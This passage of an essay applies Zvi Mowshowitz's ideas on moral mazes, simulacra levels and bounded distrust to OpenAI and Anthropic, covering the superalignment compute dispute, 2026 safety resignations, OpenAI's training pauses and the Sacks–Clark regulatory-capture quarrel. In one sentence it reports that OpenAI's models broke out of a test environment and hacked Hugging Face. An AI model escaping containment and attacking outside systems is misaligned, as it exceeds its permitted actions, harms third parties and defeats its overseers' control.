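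Other details don't fit the maze pattern well. Greg Brockman, a co-founder, reported to Murati but went around her to Altman whenever they disagreed, whereas Jackall's managers knew never to go around a boss. Personal ties at the top apparently counted for more than rank. Altman also let three allies leave the board without replacing them, which allowed the remaining members to fire him. Mowshowitz calls this "a truly epic level of incompetence". A manager who cared only about his position, and was good at protecting it, would probably not have made that mistake.

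Mowshowitz argues that if the reporting is accurate, the directors either had a duty to fire Altman or are lying. He leaves out the possibility that honest people remember a bitter fight differently. He also presumes that Murati, who later turned against the board, was an important source for Hagey. Even so, the accounts agree on a good deal, and none of it depends on how many layers of management OpenAI had.

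### Why safety staff left in 2024

In 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. Four people who worked on or closely with the team told the *New Yorker* that the team got 1% to 2% of the company's computing power, and one researcher said most of that was on the oldest machines. Jan Leike, who led the team with Sutskever, complained to Murati. She told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. OpenAI denies that it kept the better hardware for work that made money. It dissolved the team in 2024, the year Leike and Sutskever left.

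Mowshowitz is particularly angry about this case because OpenAI volunteered the promise, people acted on it, and the company then treated it as something nobody should have believed. In his 2025 post he calls the wider departures a purge. He says OpenAI lost most of its strongest alignment researchers after Altman consolidated power, and that it had used the threat of confiscating equity to keep people from speaking.

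A LessWrong commenter who applied the maze idea to OpenAI didn't think staff were forbidden to mention existential risk, but expected the company to sideline anyone whose concern was earnest enough to get in the way of its goals. Murati's reply to Leike fits that description better than anything in the board dispute. As his superior, she made clear which subject was closed, and Leike, who cared about more than the company's success, had to drop it or leave.

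A simpler explanation is that executives who wanted to keep their researchers and also sell products had a reason to promise scarce computing power and later use it elsewhere, whatever the company's structure. Leike called the promise "a pretty effective retention tool". The one conversation between Leike and Murati took place near the top, so it is weak evidence of how OpenAI's middle managers won promotion. Mowshowitz himself wrote in 2025 that OpenAI still had many excellent people working on alignment, security and safety.

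### The resignations of autumn 2026

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after three years of research on training models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He said that neither company was acting responsibly (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). He thought OpenAI's staff hadn't taken in what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood it well but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as responsible.

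Colleagues backed him in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10% and said the company had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe. Samuel Marks, another team leader there, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior people at AI companies worry more. Chief executive Dario Amodei was also conciliatory. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) quotes him as saying, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." Amodei then published a plan under which Anthropic would keep building.

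If Marks is right, this is evidence that Anthropic is not a maze. Managers in a maze are supposed to shed other loyalties as they rise, so concern about extinction ought to fall with rank. Jackall's managers could also ruin their careers by insisting on uncomfortable truths, whereas Hubinger and Marks insisted on such truths in front of a vast audience. But Anthropic presents itself as the lab most concerned with safety, so worrying aloud may help ambitious people there advance. Stronger evidence would come from what happened to staff whose worries delayed a product.

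Coxon himself thinks people stay out of fatalism. In a passage that Bengio quotes, he describes an "atmosphere of almost resignation", in which people accept the race and try to make their own work as safe as they can. They still care about the outcome, or in Mowshowitz's phrase have soul in the game, but they no longer believe they can change it. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team shortly before Coxon resigned, argues in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that competition pushes every frontier lab to spend too little on safety, and says the problem is "not about one particular company".

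Seven weeks after Coxon resigned, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, credited the company with a "relatively strong (but I think still inadequate) safety culture". He was discussing an exchange between Amodei and a critic, Nathan Calvin. Calvin had listed actions that seemed to contradict Anthropic's mission, including $500 billion in computing deals and a new safety policy that dropped the company's promise to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't show that the risks were under control. Amodei replied by listing things Anthropic had done for safety at a cost to its business, such as delaying a model and refusing to sell to companies based in China.

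Mowshowitz accepted that these choices cost Anthropic a lot, though he thought other considerations had forced several of them. Under motive ambiguity, people in a maze give up everything else to prove they want to get ahead, so a company that gives up revenue for another goal is doing roughly the opposite. But Anthropic's leaders made those choices, and they don't have to impress a boss.

### Founders, investors and rivals

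The power of founders explains much of what happened at OpenAI. Mowshowitz believes Altman now effectively controls the company and that the board's right to fire him means very little. A leader with that much power can remove his critics without help from careerist middle managers.

Anthropic's founders also have a great deal of power. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it sold shares to the public, one special share will give a company owned by its seven co-founders 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. A trust whose members have no financial stake will choose most of the directors. But Mowshowitz concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders will largely run Anthropic indefinitely, and that they and the employees together can overrule the trust.

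This could protect Anthropic for a while under Mowshowitz's theory, since founders who choose managers carefully can hold off a maze. But one reader of his work on mazes argued that the founders who stay in charge as a company gets big tend to be the ones who already know how to play corporate politics.

Investors can also cause short-sighted behaviour. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants Workers Focused on Revenue Growth Ahead of IPO* (December 2026) described reports that OpenAI wanted its staff to concentrate on short-term revenue instead of gaining users as it prepared to go public. Jackall's managers also had short horizons, but theirs arose because nobody kept a record of who did what, whereas anyone can count revenue. The two explanations overlap a little, since Mowshowitz says investors sometimes act as an extra layer of management.

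Coxon, Marks and Benton all blame the race between labs. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic told investors it would lose to its rivals unless it achieved recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. A lab that believes this will hurry even if it has only two layers of management. It will also have little slack, which Mowshowitz counts as a sign of a maze, so it is hard to use his test to distinguish a maze from a lab that is racing its rivals.

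Evidence from inside a single lab could better distinguish these explanations. The race and investors put pressure on everyone, while a maze should do the most harm among managers who manage other managers. The maze theory would gain support if those managers hid bad news more than others did and were promoted for it, and would lose some if small teams close to the top cut the same corners. No lab seems to have published such evidence.

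The labs' speed also counts against the theory. A maze is supposed to get steadily worse at its work, yet Mowshowitz says Anthropic produces very good models. OpenAI told reporters in September 2026 that it had already begun training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one. Researchers who had to spend their days on office politics could hardly keep up that pace, though sales or policy departments might be worse off. Money could also hide some decay. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand when it filed to go public, so it could waste a great deal before anyone outside noticed.

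## Judging safety claims and political arguments about AI

People outside a lab can't see how it promotes its managers, but they can read what it publishes about safety. Mowshowitz's posts on such statements tend to follow the same order. He quotes the lab at length and first treats its words as claims of fact. Then he compares them with what the lab promised earlier and what it has given up to keep its promises. Finally, he asks what other purpose the statement might serve.

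### OpenAI explains its thinking

In 2025 OpenAI published an account of how it thinks about safety and alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as intended. Mowshowitz responded in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* (2025). He called OpenAI's recent openness "extremely helpful and refreshing" and asked the other major labs to publish similar documents. He thought OpenAI had done a good job given its assumptions, but he disputed three of them.

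OpenAI assumes that AI can remain a "mere tool" under human direction, however capable it gets. Mowshowitz thinks this is possible in theory but that competition will make it almost impossible in practice. He expects people to give goals to any AI that lacks them, and to take humans out of the loop once the humans contribute nothing. OpenAI also expects more change than the world has seen since the 1500s, but he thinks it still takes for granted that savings will keep their value and that people will keep their basic rights and access to food, water and air.

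The third assumption is that progress will be continuous, without sudden jumps that make old precautions useless. In 2019 OpenAI held back its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse, and it now considers that caution out of proportion. It concludes that the way to make the next model safe is to release the current one and learn from it. Mowshowitz agrees with that policy for now, but he thinks OpenAI misreads its history. Nobody knew then what GPT-2 would make possible, and critics wanted OpenAI to publish the whole model at once, after which nobody could have switched it off. He argues that gradual release is a good policy only if a lab uses it partly "to figure out when to stop".

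This disagreement depends on whether the methods that keep today's models safe will also work on much stronger ones. If they will, every release adds useful experience. If they stop working at some point, a long run of harmless releases will reassure people until a model arrives that can do serious damage.

Nearly all of this argument is at level 1. Mowshowitz says whether he thinks OpenAI is right and doesn't ask why it published the document. The exception is the phrase "democratic values", which OpenAI uses to define misuse. He calls it a shibboleth, a phrase that shows which group a speaker belongs to. That is a level 3 reading, although he doesn't use the term. He supports this reading by asking what the phrase could rule out in practice, such as anything a majority dislikes or anything experts think changes people's minds in the wrong direction.

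Mowshowitz was less patient a year later, when OpenAI proposed an industrial policy for the arrival of superintelligence. He called the paper "a PR stunt" before discussing any of its proposals, so he doesn't always leave motive until last. He then went through the proposals one by one and liked a few, including international sharing of information about AI risks. His main factual complaint was that OpenAI would have written much the same paper about the car or the internet. He said he would believe OpenAI if it spent large amounts of money and political capital on these ideas instead of on Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes AI regulation, even at the risk of antagonising the White House adviser David Sacks.

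Adrien Ecoffet, an OpenAI researcher, told critics that he had led a group of colleagues who suggested many of the proposals. He accepted that the proposals were "just words" at that stage. His reply points to a problem with assigning a simulacra level to a company's publications. The level depends on what a speaker is trying to do, and the people who speak through a company can have different aims. Ecoffet may have meant every proposal while the executives who approved the paper wanted good publicity.

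### Altman on momentum

A statement by one person is easier to analyse. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The following month Altman told *TIME* that "getting AI safety right is more important than any company's momentum".

Mowshowitz hasn't sorted this sentence by level, but his definitions suggest four readings, each with different consequences:

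| Level | What Altman is doing | What to expect from OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Saying what he believes | It slows down even when that costs it money or its lead, and resumes once it has evidence that it can do so safely |
| 2 | Getting staff, customers or officials to trust OpenAI | It makes sacrifices that outsiders will notice, and few others |
| 3 | Siding with people who want AI to slow down | It adopts their vocabulary, with no particular effect on its training schedule |
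| 4 | Saying what feels right after a scandal | It follows no steady pattern, and his line changes with the mood |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until it had more evidence of alignment. Its new monitoring system adds roughly 20% to the compute needed for the work it covers.

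These measures are evidence against levels 3 and 4, since a slogan would have taken much less effort. The wording does show some sign of level 3. Forlini, in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), noticed that OpenAI's talk of "pacing" echoed a public letter that several leading safety experts had signed. But people can borrow a group's vocabulary and still mean what they say.

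Levels 1 and 2 are harder to tell apart. OpenAI had reason to slow down regardless of what Altman believed, because a model that breaks into other companies exposes its owner to legal and commercial risk. OpenAI's safety framework also required a pause once a model reached the "critical" threshold for hacking ability, and the company thought an unreleased model called Astra might have reached it. OpenAI deserves credit for keeping that commitment, particularly after it failed to give its superalignment team the computing power it had promised. But Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI was already rewriting the framework, so the commitment may not bind it next time.

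It is also unclear how much OpenAI was sacrificing. It kept working on products, and Altman said he still expected to release great new models soon. But Anthropic, a close rival, had just said it didn't need to pause if its safeguards were followed, so OpenAI was slowing down while Anthropic carried on.

The run on hold is a better test than the two-week pause, because OpenAI set no date for resuming it. In September OpenAI decided not to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, saying it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026). That explanation fits level 1. But by the end of that month, OpenAI was already training a much stronger model. If this was the run on hold, the hold didn't last long. To judge whether it ended too soon, an outsider would need to know what evidence OpenAI had asked for and what it got.

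Mowshowitz gave OpenAI credit in August. He said the continuing pauses fell short of a full stop but were more than empty talk, and he thought Altman's public statements had mostly been quite good. But he believed OpenAI had acted mainly because its models were misaligned, its oversight was inadequate and it had little choice. Another commentator, Joshua Saxe, welcomed this as a company rationally pursuing its own interest, and said it showed the system was working. Mowshowitz disagreed, because OpenAI had long taken less care than even a selfish company should. He still thought the pause mattered, because a company has to start with small sacrifices if it will one day have to make a large one.

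Mowshowitz's deeper objection was to OpenAI's view of monitoring, alignment and security as three safeguards that reinforce one another. He thinks alignment is the one that counts, and that the other two only limit the damage when it fails. So even if Altman were entirely sincere, Mowshowitz would expect OpenAI to fail unless it changed its approach.

### Bounded distrust

OpenAI's admission that it had seen worrying signs in its upcoming models is fairly believable, even to someone who doesn't trust the company, because the admission embarrasses it. The blogger Scott Alexander named this kind of reasoning in *Bounded Distrust* (2022), using the example of a liberal who sees a mass shooting reported on Fox News, a conservative channel. The liberal thinks Fox is biased but believes the report, because Fox doesn't invent mass shootings.

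In his reply, *On Bounded Distrust* (2022), Mowshowitz agreed that someone who knows a source's incentives, its unwritten rules and the consequences of breaking them can learn a lot from it without trusting it. He would believe the Fox report because it makes specific physical claims that people could quickly disprove, comes with live footage, and doesn't suit Fox's politics. If MSNBC, a liberal channel with a motive to report mass shootings, made the same report without footage, he would put the probability that it was true at about 95%.

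The two writers differ over how well the rules still hold. Alexander thinks everyone knows which lines the media won't cross. Mowshowitz thinks the penalty for crossing them has shrunk, especially since the pandemic, and he isn't sure where the lines are now. He also warns that a source may break even a firm rule once if the stakes are high enough. He left simulacra levels and mazes out of the essay to save space, though he thinks they are important for explaining why the rules decay.

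Mowshowitz's *How to Bounded Distrust* (2023) turns the idea into practical advice. Under the rules he describes, news writers can lie in headlines, but in the body of an article they cannot state anything that someone could show to be physically false. They can still leave things out, quote selectively and insinuate. He therefore advises readers to assume that the writer has included every fact that helps the story, and to notice what is missing. Companies and governments sometimes exaggerate by a predictable amount instead, so that "glorious harvest" means a good one and "good harvest" means famine.

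That last rule works only if the exaggeration is consistent. A reader would have had to divide the computing power OpenAI promised its superalignment team by at least ten to get the real amount, and nobody could have known that beforehand.

Mowshowitz applied the idea to AI when he discussed the *New Yorker*'s 18,000-word profile of Altman. He judged it mostly fair and "fully within the rules of Bounded Distrust", but also thought it belonged to the "make it look suspicious" school of journalism. For example, when the reporters asked to interview researchers working on existential safety, an OpenAI representative answered, "That's not, like, a thing." Without inventing anything, the reporters left the misleading impression that nobody at OpenAI works on the problem. Mowshowitz pointed out that the term isn't standard, though he thought the representative should have understood it. He also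 quoted an OpenAI employee who said that the alignment team was one of the company's largest research programmes.

Mowshowitz considers Altman a habitual liar, but when Altman and Elon Musk gave conflicting accounts of their falling-out, he believed Altman's because it fitted what he already knew.

A reader might judge the parts of a story separately. Dario Amodei, who worked at OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic, says he found a contract clause that let Microsoft block OpenAI from merging with anyone, and that Altman denied the clause existed until Amodei read it aloud. The clause is probably real, because other people could check the contract. Amodei's account of the conversation is less certain, since he now runs a rival company and Altman says he doesn't remember it.

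Readers have tested these rules only casually. One applied them to a Reuters report on protesters storming government buildings in Brazil and reached an interpretation that sounded like a conspiracy theory. But the reader also inferred that the buildings must have been empty, because the report mentioned no frightened staff, and another news site confirmed that Congress was in recess. Someone else proposed a proper experiment in which people would use the rules to interpret articles and then investigate what had really happened, but nobody seems to have run it.

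Another reader asked whether a claim must be true if two opposing sides both assert it. Someone replied with the counterexample of a small terrorist group that wants to look powerful and a government that may be glad to agree that it is, because the government wants a bigger budget. Similarly, a lab looking for investors and a campaigner looking for regulation may both benefit from saying that the next AI model will be dangerously powerful, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

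### Was Jack Clark sincere?

In an October 2025 speech at The Curve, an AI conference, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark described AI as a "real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine" and said he was deeply afraid. His evidence included a new Anthropic model that sometimes seemed aware that it was a tool. Clark published the speech as *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (2025), adding that his argument doesn't depend on whether AI is conscious. He fears these systems because nobody can fully explain or predict them. He asked people at the labs to tell the public about their worries, listen to the response and build policy from it.

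Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, replied that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also blamed it for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups, as Pietsch reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (2025). Regulatory capture usually means that an industry gets control of the rules meant to restrain it. Sacks meant that Anthropic was scaring governments into passing rules that suited it.

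In *AI #138 Part 2* (2025), Mowshowitz called the speech sincere and Sacks's reply a lie. He quoted the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who argued that nobody would publish something that sounds so strange to ordinary people unless they believed it. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (2025), Albergotti also concluded, from years of listening to companies, that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking". Such judgements are useful but hard for others to check.

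Mowshowitz's evidence about Anthropic's lobbying is easier to check. The only state bill he could remember it endorsing outright was California's SB 53, which Sacks had praised the week before as a possible model for national law. Anthropic had insisted on weakening an earlier, stricter California bill, SB 1047, and never endorsed the weakened version. It had lobbied against a federal ban on state AI laws, but so had Mowshowitz, who thought such a ban shouldn't come before there were federal rules. He added that a company seeking favours from regulators would be unlikely to antagonise the White House.

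This is a good case against the claim that Anthropic was behind a wave of state laws, but weaker evidence that Sacks was lying. Mowshowitz wrote that he couldn't think of a way Sacks could fail to know his claim was false, but there is one in his own theory, since people at level 3 have a reason not to learn facts that would embarrass their side. Mowshowitz also said Sacks was deliberately trying to turn a bipartisan issue into a partisan one, and accused him in turn of attempting regulatory capture. He was attributing motives to Sacks roughly as Sacks had to Clark, although he also dealt with the facts.

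Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser on AI, made a better case for that side. He argued that AI safety organisations do good technical work but hire people who already agree with one another. He asked how many of their staff put the chance of disaster below 10%, and why the same few funders pay for most forecasts of AI progress. He also imagined people in the 1990s deciding that Google's search engine threatened mankind and stopping a useful technology. Mowshowitz thought the complaint about narrow views was fair for forecasts and advocacy. He replied that almost nobody had raised such alarms about search, whereas many people have raised them about AI, some long before the technology arrived. Ó hÉigeartaigh conceded that safety groups had lobbied and had influenced the previous administration.

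Clark's reply to Sacks was conciliatory. He said Anthropic had learned from its start-up customers that simple rules would help them, particularly rules that exempt small companies. He also said he would prefer a single federal standard. Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026, after leaving his White House post, according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026). A reply archived by The Code, apparently written by Amodei, compares fair institutions to courts, which can seem elitist but protect vulnerable people better than a mob does. According to the reply, Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down the leading AI companies and help smaller ones.

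In November 2026 Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposes outside testing of frontier labs' models and government power to block risky training. Sacks called that plan regulatory capture too, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Mowshowitz doesn't seem to have answered the charge this time. His 2025 defence would only partly apply, because it relied on Anthropic having asked for very little. Now that Anthropic is asking for more, it matters more what the rules would do.

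"Regulatory capture" combines a claim about motive with a claim about effect. Amodei could sincerely propose rules that only a rich company can afford to follow, or propose rules that the public needs while looking for an advantage. Someone deciding whether to support the proposals should find out who would have to comply and what it would cost them, neither of which depends on his motives. Mowshowitz says he turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic to avoid bias, which gives him an unusual claim to neutrality about the company but doesn't settle what its proposals would do.

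### Too literal or too suspicious

Treating statements first as claims of fact can mislead, because some were never meant that way. In early 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Altman wanted to raise five to seven trillion dollars to make chips. A reader complained that Mowshowitz had taken at face value a figure chosen for strategic reasons. It could have been an opening bid, or a way to make a smaller sum look modest. Altman joked on Twitter, "fk it why not 8". Later reporting gives the reader's scepticism some support, since many OpenAI employees learned of the plan from the newspaper. But Altman could have been serious about the plan without telling staff.

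Mowshowitz can also be careless with other people's words. In *On Bounded Distrust* he summarized the early official line on Covid as saying that masks don't work for ordinary people. A reader checked the wording and found that Fauci had said a mask "might even block a droplet" but wasn't perfect protection. Fauci's statement was misleading without being flatly false, the kind of distinction the essay tells people to notice. Another reader replied that the US Surgeon General had come much closer to saying that masks don't work. Mowshowitz's posts on AI often include long quotations, which make mistakes like this easier to catch.

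The opposite mistake is to explain the motive behind an argument without answering it. Mowshowitz has complained about this for years, and *AI #64* (2024) has a section on people who assume that everyone is "talking their books", or arguing for whatever helps their investments. He sometimes comes close to it himself. In 2023 he tried to explain why two thinkers he admired had written so badly about AI. He suggested they believed that the public couldn't handle nuance and that a single dial, running from restriction to progress, governed AI, housing and energy alike. On this theory, they argued against any talk of AI's dangers because it would turn the dial toward restriction. If he is right, this explains why their arguments were poor, but it isn't evidence about how dangerous AI is.
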